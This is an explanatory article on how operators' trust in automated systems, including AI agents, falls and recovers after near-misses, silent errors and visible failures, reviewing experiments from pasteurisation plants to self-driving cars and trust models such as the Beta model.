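# How operators' trust in AI systems changes after near-misses, silent errors and visible failures

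## What counts as trust, a near-miss, a silent error and a visible failure?

Trust in automation is a field of research on how people come to depend on machines that do part of their work, and how experience with those machines changes that dependence. It developed within human factors, the study of people at work with technical systems. Sustained research began in the 1980s. In one early experiment, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pump sometimes failed. Psychologists and engineers have since studied pilots, drivers and users of medical decision aids. These are all operators, people who use or supervise an automated system and can accept, check or override what it does. The newest operators supervise AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages.

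Operators can go wrong by trusting too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust has become the classic one, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

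People revise their trust in a system as they watch it succeed and fail. The same error may cause visible harm, cause no harm, or go unnoticed for weeks. Comparing how these cases affect trust requires precise terms for both the operator's state of mind and the incident.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". By this definition, an operator trusts a machine only when they have something to lose and do not know exactly what it will do.

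Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation about what someone will do, a willingness to be vulnerable to them, or the state of being vulnerable itself. Lee and See organised these definitions using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They classify trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour it can lead to.

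Suppose an AI agent manages a company's databases and an operator must approve its commands. The operator has watched the agent delete expired test data fifty times without a mistake and believes it is good at the job. Trust is the operator's feeling that the agent will get the next deletion right, and reliance is the act of approving that command without reading it.

Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. An operator who trusts the agent may still read every command because company rules demand it, while one who distrusts it may approve commands unread because forty are waiting. Lee and See name workload, lack of time and the effort of engaging the automation among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. They also name self-confidence. Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the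 job by hand.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and it leads to misuse, which is relying on the system where that is not justified. Distrust is trust that falls short of them, and it leads to disuse, which is rejecting a system that would have helped. Complacency is the related behaviour of checking a system less than its reliability warrants.

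An operator's trust can be about right on average and still be too imprecise to be useful. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Resolution is poor if an agent improves from one bad deletion in ten to one in a thousand and the operator's trust barely changes. Specificity is the degree to which trust depends on the particular function or time. An operator with high functional specificity might trust the agent to summarize a database but not to delete one. With high temporal specificity, the operator would trust it less on the morning after an untested update.

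In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the system's reliability and so can tell whose trust is well calibrated. A company that has deployed an AI agent usually has only an estimate of the agent's reliability, based partly on the errors that somebody happened to notice.

### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) lists thirty ways they have tried to measure it: sixteen kinds of self-report, nine kinds of behaviour and a handful of physiological signals. The measures that matter for studying incidents are questionnaires, single ratings that participants repeat during the task, and records of what the operator did.

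The most cited trust questionnaire is a checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements, some about the system's reliability and integrity, others about its deceptiveness or the likelihood that it will cause harm. Later studies found that the checklist leans towards positive answers and is less sensitive than other scales. For research on errors, a more serious problem is that participants usually fill it in after a block of trials or at the end of the session, because it is long. An operator who has been losing trust for an hour can then give the same score as one who has been gaining it, so a score at the end of a session doesn't show how trust changed during it.

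Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, took a rating after every trial instead. Their 75 participants looked through 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial a participant chose a picture, saw the recommendation of an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether that answer was right. The aid was correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The participant then marked a point on a line between "I don't trust it at all" and "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a number from 0 to 100. The quantity of interest is the change from one trial to the next:

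trust adjustment(*i*) = trust(*i*) − trust(*i* − 1)

An adjustment is the change in a participant's trust rating from one rating to the next. If the rating drops from 72 to 60 after a wrong recommendation, the adjustment is −12. Forty ratings give 39 adjustments per person, and the researchers can match each one to what the aid had just done.

Drivers can give such ratings too. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulator with a car that mostly drove itself and let them watch YouTube on a tablet. The experimenters asked them over an intercom, eight times in each fifteen-minute drive, to rate how much they trusted the system at that moment from 1 to 7.

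Every such question interrupts the task, and a single question may be less reliable than a long scale. The choice of measure can also determine the finding. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier studies that disagreed about whether an early or a late failure damages trust more. The study that found late failures worse used a questionnaire after the session, when a late failure was still fresh in participants' minds. The other found early failures worse after adding up ratings given during the session. Ebinger and colleagues think adding up the ratings produced that result, because participants who had an early failure gave more of their ratings while trust was still low.

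Trust can also be inferred from behaviour, without asking the operator anything. In the database example, a log would show how often the operator approved a command, opened it to check it, or stopped the agent and did the work by hand. Researchers call checking "verification" and taking over "intervention", and treat both as signs of low trust. Logs record every decision without interrupting the operator, but they are easy to misread. A busy operator may approve everything for lack of time, people fall back on their own judgement when the stakes are high, and there is some evidence that operators with too little to do check more.

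People's reported trust in an automated aid and their reliance on it may not change together. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) analysed data from 80 people who judged whether a field of coloured squares held more blue or more orange, when the true split was 51 to 49. After answering, participants saw an automated aid's answer and could change their own. The researchers measured how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Over six blocks of fifty trials, the aid improved from 50% correct to 100% for half the participants and got worse at the same rate for the other half. Reported trust stayed flat in both groups. Switching rose as the aid improved and fell as it got worse, but only by two or three percentage points per block, and only the difference between the groups was statistically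 clear. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants had too little feedback to judge even their own performance, which may partly explain the flat trust ratings.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that correlated trust with dependence across people and found that the correlation was on average quite low. People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Lee and See cite an older experiment in which, surprisingly, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. A fall in reported trust after an error therefore does not show that operators checked the automation more.

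### Four questions about an incident

The database agent discussed earlier is clearing out old test data when it issues a command to delete the live database of customer orders. How operators interpret this depends on what happens next. Four questions distinguish the possibilities: did the system err, was anyone harmed, when did someone notice the error, and who learned of it?

It can be hard to tell whether the system erred. If the operator typed the wrong database name and the agent followed the instruction, the customers lose as much as if the agent had made the mistake, but the loss is poor evidence that the agent is unreliable. A reviewer may also block a deletion that was correct. An operator who mistakes either case for an agent error will adjust their trust for the wrong reason. In every row of the table below, the agent did err.

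| What becomes of the wrong command | Harm | When someone notices | Who learns of it | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reads it and refuses it | None | Before it runs | The reviewer, and anyone the reviewer tells | Caught error (a near-miss) |
| It runs, but an engineer happens to have copied the database the night before | None that lasts | Within minutes | The team | Lucky escape (a near-miss) |
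| It runs, the agent's log shows a routine clean-up, and the orders are gone for good | Yes | Weeks later | Whoever goes looking for an old order | Silent error |
| It runs, and the operator watches the orders vanish | Yes | At once | The operator and colleagues | Visible failure |
| It runs, and customers who have lost their orders complain in public | Yes | At once | Customers, competitors, the press | Public failure, and a visible one |

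These categories can overlap. An error is silent if there is no sign of it when it happens, even if it does no harm, as when the agent deletes something that nobody will ever want. A silent error may also become a public failure later, if customers discover it. The weeks between the deletion and its discovery are the detection lag, during which the operator has good reason to count the command among the agent's successes.

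Whether an incident is a caught error or a lucky escape can depend on a detail that the operator's screen doesn't show. If deleted data is restored from a backup that the company makes every night and practises restoring, the deletion is a caught error, because the backup is a safeguard. If the data is restored from a private copy that an engineer made for some other purpose, the recovery is a lucky escape.

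The agent issues the same command in every row, so the command counts equally against it each time. But people sometimes rate the same decision as worse because it happened to turn out badly. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and Yang and colleagues applied the idea to trust in machines. The evidence about everything around the agent does differ from row to row. The reviewer's refusal shows that the review step worked at least once. The engineer's copy is no evidence that the company's defences work, because the command had already got past them. Under Lee and See's concept of functional specificity, a careful operator would trust the agent less after either event, but would trust the review step a little more only after the refusal.

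### Competing definitions of a near-miss

Researchers agree that a near-miss could have ended badly but did not, though they disagree about what must have prevented the harm. The definition Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley use in their experiments requires luck. In *Close encounters*, Dillon uses the term for cases where disaster was a real prospect and only chance spared the people involved. Dillon's examples come from natural hazards: a random pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide, or a hurricane weakens just before it hits a city. These cases need not involve any error, and people may take the escape as a sign of resilience or of vulnerability. By this definition, the engineer's spare copy makes the deletion a near-miss, but the reviewer's refusal does not.

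Safety schemes in medicine and industry often define near-misses more broadly. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004), a US report on medical error, counts an act or omission that could have harmed a patient as a near-miss if chance, prevention or mitigation averted the harm. A patient who receives the wrong drug and happens not to react to it is protected by chance. A nurse who spots a lethal overdose before giving it prevents the harm, much as the reviewer did with the deletion. Staff who give the overdose but discover it early and counter it with an antidote mitigate it, which is roughly comparable to restoring a database from a planned backup.

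Definitions of a near-miss can vary even within one organisation. A primer from AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, defines a near-miss as an event that caused no injury "only because of chance", but then allows for early detection as well as luck. Elsewhere, AHRQ sorts incidents by whether they reached the patient and whether they did harm, and prefers the term "close call" for all the harmless ones. Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024) consulted health professionals, regulators and people from other high-reliability industries for *Updating Eindhoven*, and found no clear agreement on what a near-miss is. For AI agents, the official US definition of a "control near-miss" depends on a foreseeable or imminent risk and does not require luck (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, 2026).

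An experiment on lucky escapes may therefore be a poor guide to how operators respond when a colleague catches an error, even if both events are called near-misses. The definition also changes the count. Suppose that in one month reviewers refuse twenty wrong deletions, and an engineer reverses one more that they missed because he happens to have a spare copy. That month had twenty-one near-misses under the National Academies' definition but only one under Dillon's. A manager could take the larger number to mean that the agent is bad or that the reviewers are good. The single lucky escape is harder to dismiss, since the reviewers failed to stop that command.

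## How does trust fall and recover when an automated system makes an error?

Most experiments on trust in automation have used the simplest kind of error, one that the operator learns about straight away. Trust usually rises slowly while the system works, falls sharply when it fails, and rises again if it goes back to working. This recovery took one or two further uses in some experiments and about twenty in others.

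### A faulty pump

John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant is the classic record of this pattern. As Yang and colleagues describe it, participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

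Lee and Moray summarised the ratings in an equation. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reprinted it when they adapted it to fighter pilots. With the coefficients multiplied out, it reads:

trust(*t*) = 0.570 × trust(*t* − 1) − 0.740 × fault(*t*) + 0.296 × fault(*t* − 1) + 0.062 × performance(*t*) − 0.013 × performance(*t* − 1)

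Here *t* is the trial number. Fault is a code for the size of the pump's error, from 1 (15%) to 4 (35%), and performance is the plant's output as a percentage of the best possible. The first term means that 57% of the trust from one trial carries over to the next.

If the largest fault lasts for one trial and also cuts performance by 20 points, trust falls by 4.2 points in that trial. Over the next three trials, with the pump working again, trust is about 0.9, 0.5 and then 0.3 points below its old level. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling until it is 6.4 points down. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) similarly reported, from the same line of experiments, that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

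According to this equation, an error causes a large but brief drop in trust. In later experiments, trust recovered much more slowly in some tasks and about as quickly in others.

### One wrong diagnosis among twenty right ones

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Whenever a part such as a valve broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels and flow readings before confirming it. If they confirmed it, the aid carried out the repair.

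The experiment had 88 participants in four groups, two of which worked long enough to show how trust recovers. In one, the aid got 20 diagnoses right before it got one wrong. In the other, it got the first diagnosis wrong, the next 20 right, and the one after that wrong.

In the group with the late failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the single failure. In the group with the early failure, trust fell immediately and was still down after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but did not reach the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

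Manzey and colleagues concluded that it took about 20 successes to make up for one failure. That figure is approximate because students rated their trust only before each block and at the end of the session, so the last rating before the second failure came after about 15 correct diagnoses. The 20 diagnoses are also not directly comparable to a few trials in Lee and Moray's plant, where a trial probably gave the operator more to watch than a single diagnosis does.

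The students did not check less as their trust recovered. Those who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the other group, and the difference did not clearly shrink over the session. Across all four groups, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. An early error can therefore leave operators less prone to complacency even after they report trusting the system again. In Lee's dissertation, operators also monitored automation more often when they distrusted it.

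### Malfunctions and takeover requests in a self-driving car

Trust recovered much faster in two driving-simulator experiments. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while their car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. After each overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway, giving a warning, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. By the seventh and last manoeuvre of the main drive, their trust did not differ clearly from that of participants whose car had never malfunctioned.

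Participants also experienced takeover requests, in which the car reaches a limit that its designers foresaw and hands control back to the driver. Although these requests are part of the design and not errors, trust dipped after the first one and then recovered. It did not recover after a second request late in the session. Among drivers who had seen no malfunction, trust went from 5.72 to 5.12 and then to 5.02. The researchers took only one more rating after that request, so trust may have recovered later.

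The second experiment left out the takeover requests and tested whether advance information makes a difference. Of its 47 participants, 23 experienced a malfunction. Twelve of these had learned beforehand that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and they had experienced such a stop in a practice drive. The other eleven knew only that the car had a safe mode.

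| Participants who experienced a malfunction | Trust before it | Trust just after it | Trust after the next manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, little advance information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, full advance information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The dip in trust almost disappeared in the informed group. Both groups trusted the car about equally before the main drive, so the warning itself had not lowered trust.

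With only eleven or twelve people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest dip in trust. It also combined an explanation with practice, so their effects can't be separated. In the first experiment, everyone had experienced a malfunction during practice without hearing what caused it, and trust still dipped during the real drive. That suggests the explanation was what mattered, although a comparison across two experiments is weak evidence.

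Drivers may have regained trust so much faster than the students in Manzey and colleagues' study because of how the car failed. It signalled the failure and stopped safely, so drivers learned at the same moment that the automation had failed and that the backup worked. The life-support aid presented its wrong diagnosis exactly like a right one, so a student who caught it had reason to doubt every later diagnosis too.

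It is also unclear whether people get used to failures. The second failure reduced trust less than the first in the life-support task, but the second takeover request did more lasting damage than the first. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a construction robot fell by almost the same amount in each of two tasks. The 30 participants rated the robot at 76.5 out of 100 after a success and 57.0 after a failure. The robot then apologised and went on to the second task, where trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1.

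### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that reproduces much of this pattern with four numbers per person. Two of them are running totals: α stands for the evidence in the system's favour and β for the evidence against it. Each success adds an amount w_s to α, and each failure adds an amount w_f to β. Expected trust is the favourable share of the total:

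expected trust = α / (α + β)

The model is named after the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on α and β. It represents trust at any moment as one of these curves, and the formula gives the curve's average. The starting values of α and β describe what the operator believes before seeing the system work. The larger their sum, the less a single event changes trust.

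An operator with α = 8 and β = 2 has a trust level of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80. If each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 3 to β, one failure lowers trust to 8/13, or about 0.62, and twelve successes then restore it to 20/25 = 0.80. If a failure adds only 1, trust drops to 8/11, or about 0.73, and four successes restore it.

| Weight of a failure (w_f), when w_s = 1 | Trust after one failure | Successes needed to return to 0.80 | Long-run trust if the system is right 90% of the time |
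|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 20 | 0.64 |

After one failure, trust returns to its previous level after (w_f / w_s) × (α / β) successes, where α and β are the values from before the failure. This number is larger when the operator's trust was higher before the failure. At a trust of 0.95, α is 19 times β, so recovery takes 19 successes even if a success and a failure have equal weight.

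The last column follows from what happens over a long period of use. The starting values stop mattering, and trust in a system with reliability *r* settles at:

long-run trust = *r* × w_s / (*r* × w_s + (1 − *r*) × w_f)

Trust settles at the system's actual reliability, *r*, if failures and successes count equally, and below *r* if failures count for more.

The bottom row of the table comes close to what Manzey and colleagues found, if their students began with a trust of about 0.80. The first failure lowers trust to 0.53, and 20 successes bring it back to 0.80. A second failure then lowers it only to 0.70, because the operator has more evidence by then. The order of events makes no difference in this model, so 20 successes followed by one failure also return trust to 0.80. The group with the late failure did end up near its starting point, but the model cannot explain why a late failure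 left less trust than an early one in one of the studies that Ebinger and colleagues discuss.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones flagged possible threats in the images they took, and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They gave the model each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth rating after that, and used it to predict the rest. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation. The fitted weight on failures (w_f) was generally larger than the weight on successes (w_s).

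The model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust rose and fell throughout, and four participants reported very low trust almost all the time. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), on automated driving, also describes large differences between people, some of whom started with high trust and kept it. On average, trust in that experiment rebuilt more slowly after a failure than it had first built up, though this average may not describe any one operator well.

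### When the system gets better or worse

Guo and Yang acknowledge that the Beta model assumes a system's reliability stays the same. Real systems often improve with updates or deteriorate as conditions change. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge which of two colours was dominant in a display, with advice from an automated aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. For one group, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and trust started high and also fell. For another group, reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but trust still fell. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust rose too.

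Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that people have difficulty regaining trust after using an unreliable system, and advised against introducing automation before it is reliable enough. The starting point in the 50% group was extreme, since an aid that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than chance. The decline in trust may also depend on details of the experiment, because reported trust stayed flat in Holland and colleagues' very similar experiment.

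The Beta model may explain why operators might trust an improving system too little. If the same operator as before (α = 8, β = 2, w_s = 1, w_f = 3) uses an aid whose accuracy rises from 50% to 100% in equal steps over six blocks of fifty trials, expected trust drops to 0.30 after the first block. By the end it has climbed only to 0.51, although the aid has just been right fifty times in a row. Even with equal weights it would reach only 0.75, because early failures stay in the total permanently. In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, the effect of a fault fades within a few trials. The results for improving systems suggest that people remember failures for longer than that, but nobody in these experiments measured how much longer.

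### Is it a mistake to give failures more weight?

Trust usually falls more after a failure than it rises after a success, which researchers often describe as a negativity bias. Much of the difference can be explained without a bias, because the operator already expected a success and seeing one changes little. In the Beta model with equal weights for successes and failures, an operator whose trust is 0.80 gains 0.018 after a success and loses 0.073 after a failure, four times as much. Yang and colleagues measured average rises of 1.2 to 1.9 points and average falls of 3.7 to 5.0, a ratio of roughly three to one. The equal-weight model gives that ratio at a trust of 0.75, which is within the range their participants reported.

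Guo and Yang's estimates are better evidence that operators give failures extra weight, because their model separates the weights from the effect of prior trust. If the weight on failures (w_f) is larger than the weight on successes (w_s), the operator's trust will be lower than the system's reliability. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the trust of an operator who gives each failure three times the weight of a success will settle at 0.75, and the operator may turn down useful help.

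Trust depends on whether a system helps operators reach their goals, and an error can set them back more than a success helps. Suppose each correct deletion by a database agent saves the operator one minute, and each wrong one takes three minutes to repair. With weights of w_s = 1 for successes and w_f = 3 for failures, long-run trust is the minutes saved divided by the total minutes saved and lost. It is above 0.5 exactly when the agent saves more time than it loses. At 90% reliability, trust is 0.75, so the agent is worth using. If a wrong deletion took twenty minutes to repair, trust at the same reliability would be 0.31, and the operator would do better working by hand.

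On this view, it is reasonable to give more weight to failures with worse consequences. But an operator may count those consequences twice, first by rating the agent lower because its errors are serious, and then by treating that rating as an estimate of reliability and demanding extra certainty because the stakes are high.

A failure can also be a sign of more to come. A pump that has just malfunctioned may be broken, and the operator can't tell from one good trial that it is fixed. Raeth and Reising report a related argument by the human factors researcher Victor Riley. If a pilot can do a task by hand and uses automation only to save effort, a failure matters more to the pilot than a recovery does, so it makes sense to switch the automation off quickly and turn it back on slowly. In one of Riley's experiments, danger had no effect on trust until the automation had failed a second time,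 which suggests that people take the stakes into account once they have reason to doubt the system.

A direct test would vary the consequences of an error while keeping the system's reliability the same. If giving failures extra weight is a sensible response to their consequences, that weight should shrink when the consequences are minor. Manzey and colleagues paid their students a flat €70, so the aid's mistakes cost them no money, yet the students still needed about 20 successes for their trust to recover from one failure. That looks more like a bias than a calculation, unless the students were responding to the stakes of the simulated job.

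## Does trust fall less when an error does no harm?

Trust seems to fall only a little less after a harmless error than after a harmful one. In the experiment that tested this most directly, an error that did the participant no harm lowered trust about three quarters as much as one that led to a wrong answer. Several experiments found clear drops in trust when nothing bad had happened. No experiment has yet separated the effect of harm from the effects of other things that tend to come with it.

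Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary patients, Mark and Brian, who have identical symptoms. A clinical decision system wrongly concludes that neither needs a colonoscopy. Mark, who worries about his health and has full insurance, asks for one anyway, and doctors find and remove cancerous polyps. Brian can't afford one and soon learns that he has colon cancer. The system made the same mistake both times, so anyone who trusts it less after hearing about Brian than after hearing about Mark is showing outcome bias.

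In earlier experiments on how people judge other people, participants typically rated a medical decision or a gamble, learned how it turned out, and rated it again. The odds didn't change between the two ratings, and in some experiments participants knew them exactly, so a lower rating after a bad result could only be due to the result.

### A mistake the operator can overrule

Yang and colleagues looked for the same bias in their picture-recognition task, in which participants could change their answer after seeing the aid's recommendation. The screen showed only whether the final answer was right, but because there were just two pictures to choose from, participants could also tell whether the aid had been right.

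This design separates the aid's errors from their consequences, because a wrong recommendation does no harm to a participant who ignores it.

| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
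| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

When participants had the right answer and the aid contradicted it, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the aid and got the trial wrong, and by 3.7 points if they kept their answer. The test of this difference used the 53 of the 75 participants who had usable trials of both kinds. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = .01) but is modest, averaging about a third of its standard deviation across participants (*d* = 0.36). The aid's overall reliability had no clear effect on how much trust changed after a trial.

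Errors in this experiment did very little harm. Participants earned $10 plus a performance bonus of $1 to $5. If the bonus rose evenly with the number of right answers, each wrong answer cost about ten cents. A larger loss might well have widened the gap.

Outcomes mattered less when the aid was right. Trust rose by 1.9 points when good advice led to a right answer and by 1.6 points when participants ignored it and got the trial wrong, but the difference was not clear (*p* = .29). Yang and colleagues suspect that people protected their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit for saving them from a mistake.

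### Was it the harm that mattered?

The aid's errors were part of the experiment's design, but their consequences depended on what participants chose to do. Someone who gives up a right answer is probably in a different state of mind from someone who keeps it. Each person served as their own comparison, so stable differences between trusting and suspicious people can't explain the result, but differences between trials still could.

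People are more likely to give in when they trust the aid more, and they then have more trust to lose. In the Beta model, the fall after a failure is proportional to the trust just before it, other things being equal. This would explain the whole gap only if trust had been about 35% higher before the trials in which people gave in (81 instead of 60, for example), which is a large difference for the same person within half an hour. Timing could explain more of the gap, since an early error, when the participant has seen little of the aid, should lower trust more than a late one. If people gave in mostly in the early trials, a gap would appear even if the outcome had no effect on trust.

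The difficulty of the pictures probably had the opposite effect. People tend to give in to the aid on pairs they find hard, and earlier experiments by Madhavan and colleagues found that trust suffers less when an aid fails on a hard task than on an easy one. This would have reduced the falls in trust after wrong final answers, so the true effect of the outcome could be larger than 1.3 points. Yang and colleagues recorded each participant's confidence in the first answer, the trust rating before each trial and the order of the trials. An analysis that accounted for all three would do much to settle the question.

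Even if the gap is real, the harm itself may not be the cause. In the second row of the table, the participant and the aid were both wrong at first, and the final answer was wrong too. The loss was the same as in the top row, but the participant would have lost anyway. Trust fell by 4.2 points, only half a point more than after a harmless error. The difference between this row and the top one was itself marginal (*p* = .07), so it is only weak evidence that people may resent an aid for talking them out of a right answer more than they mind being wrong.

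People's behavior shows a similar pattern. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people relied on an AI less in the next task after following its advice had left them with a worse prediction than their own. Their next prediction also tended to be less accurate. This analysis was exploratory, and it has a problem that the picture task avoids. A numerical prediction can be slightly or badly wrong, so the advice that did the most harm was also the worst advice, and people had good reason to trust the AI less because of it.

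In the near-misses that Yang and colleagues studied, participants caught the aid's error by sticking to the right answer, so the experiment compares caught errors with visible failures. The closest case to a lucky escape would be a trial in which the participant and the aid were both wrong at first but the final answer was right. Only one participant ever reached the right answer this way, because it means rejecting a picture that the participant had chosen from memory and the aid had also suggested. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond when luck alone saves them. Research on hurricanes and spacecraft, where escapes often owe more to luck, suggests that the response may be quite different.

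### Near-misses in automated vehicles

A near-miss in a vehicle is more frightening than a wrong answer in a memory test, and a passenger has less chance to prevent it. Proctor (2023), in *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes trials that the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover ran with a self-driving pod travelling at about 6 mph. Passengers rode alone, with an emergency stop button, on nine trips of about four minutes each, and filled in a trust questionnaire after every trip. On one trip the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 cm away, and lost all power five seconds later. The wall was a fabric sheet and the stop was programmed, but passengers learned this only after the trial.

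Twenty-five people experienced this scare on their fifth trip. Their trust dropped sharply, recovered immediately on the following trips, and by the seventh trip was higher than just before the scare. The scare may not have caused this increase, because trust also rose steadily in an earlier trial in which 20 people took eight uneventful trips.

Another 25 people had the incident on their first trip. Their trust dropped by about the same amount, but it took around seven trips to return to its level before that first trip. By the end of the ninth trip, the two groups reported identical trust. Both had by then had eight good trips and one bad one, and in the Beta model trust depends only on those totals.

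Proctor suggests that passengers who had already had four good trips took the stop for a momentary glitch. That is plausible, but the two groups came from separate trials and may have differed in other ways, and Proctor warns against generalising from such small samples. Ebinger and colleagues compared early and late failures within a single experiment, in which the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Trust fell by an average of 31% when the swerves came early in the drive and 35% when they came late, with no clear difference between the two. This matches the pod trials' result for the size of the initial drop, but the late swerves came too close to the end of the drive to compare the recoveries properly.

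These incidents hurt nobody, but drivers' trust in the car fell by about a third after the swerves. Even the prospect of harm may lower trust. In another part of the same experiment, average trust was 5.72 out of 7 on a sunny drive and 3.77 on a drive with heavy rain, slight swerves within the lane and a threat to withhold half the participants' pay. Drivers also took manual control more than twice as often on the rainy drive. The rain, swerves and threat came together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

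What the passengers in the pod thought had happened is harder to determine. Some may have believed that the brakes had saved them, in which case they might have seen the incident as a caught error and even a reason to trust the pod more. Others may have thought that the pod had broken down and happened to stop in time. These beliefs should affect trust differently, but a single trust score can't show which one a passenger held.

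How researchers measure trust is a further difficulty. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 25 drivers who each went through eight near-misses in a simulator. In each near-miss, an experimenter in a linked simulator steered another car towards the participant's. The researchers collected trust ratings and scored how high the drivers' hands were on the steering wheel around the collision alert, from 1 (resting off the wheel) to 5 (at the top). They treated a higher position as a sign of lower trust.

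Hand position and trust ratings gave different results. The researchers had told one group to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, and the other only to be ready to take over. The first group held their hands higher, averaging 3.60 against 2.45, but the two groups gave similar trust ratings. Petkac and colleagues conclude that behaviour may reveal aspects of trust that questionnaires miss. A simpler explanation is that the first group was following its instructions. Both groups raised their hands very slightly as the danger approached, but they could just as well have been preparing to steer.

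Another driver caused the danger in these near-misses, so the automation had not clearly made a mistake. The experiment also had no group that drove without near-misses and no group that was meant to crash, so it can't show whether a near-miss lowers trust less than a crash does.

### A failure that made most drivers crash

An experiment with students at Old Dominion University comes closer to a comparison with damage, though the damage was simulated. Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, had 122 people take seven drives in a simulated self-driving car and rate their trust after each. At the end of the fourth drive, roadworks blocked the lane. By random assignment, the car steered around them, beeped about six seconds ahead to signal the driver to take over, or carried straight on without warning.

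Of the 42 drivers whose car gave no warning, 26 crashed, compared with one of the 42 who heard warning beeps. Both groups then trusted the car less than drivers whose car had handled the situation by itself did, but the difference in trust between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant (*p* = .229).

| What the car did at the roadworks | Drivers | Crashes | Shortfall in trust afterwards, compared with no error |
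|---|---|---|---|
| Steered around them | 38 | None | – |
| Asked the driver to take over | 42 | 1 | About 0.67 standard deviations |
| Carried on without warning | 42 | 26 | About 0.93 standard deviations |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the test statistics that Mishler reports. A request for help, which almost everyone handled safely, lowered trust about 70% as much as a failure that made most people crash. This is close to the ratio in the picture task, but the experiments are so different that the match may be a coincidence.

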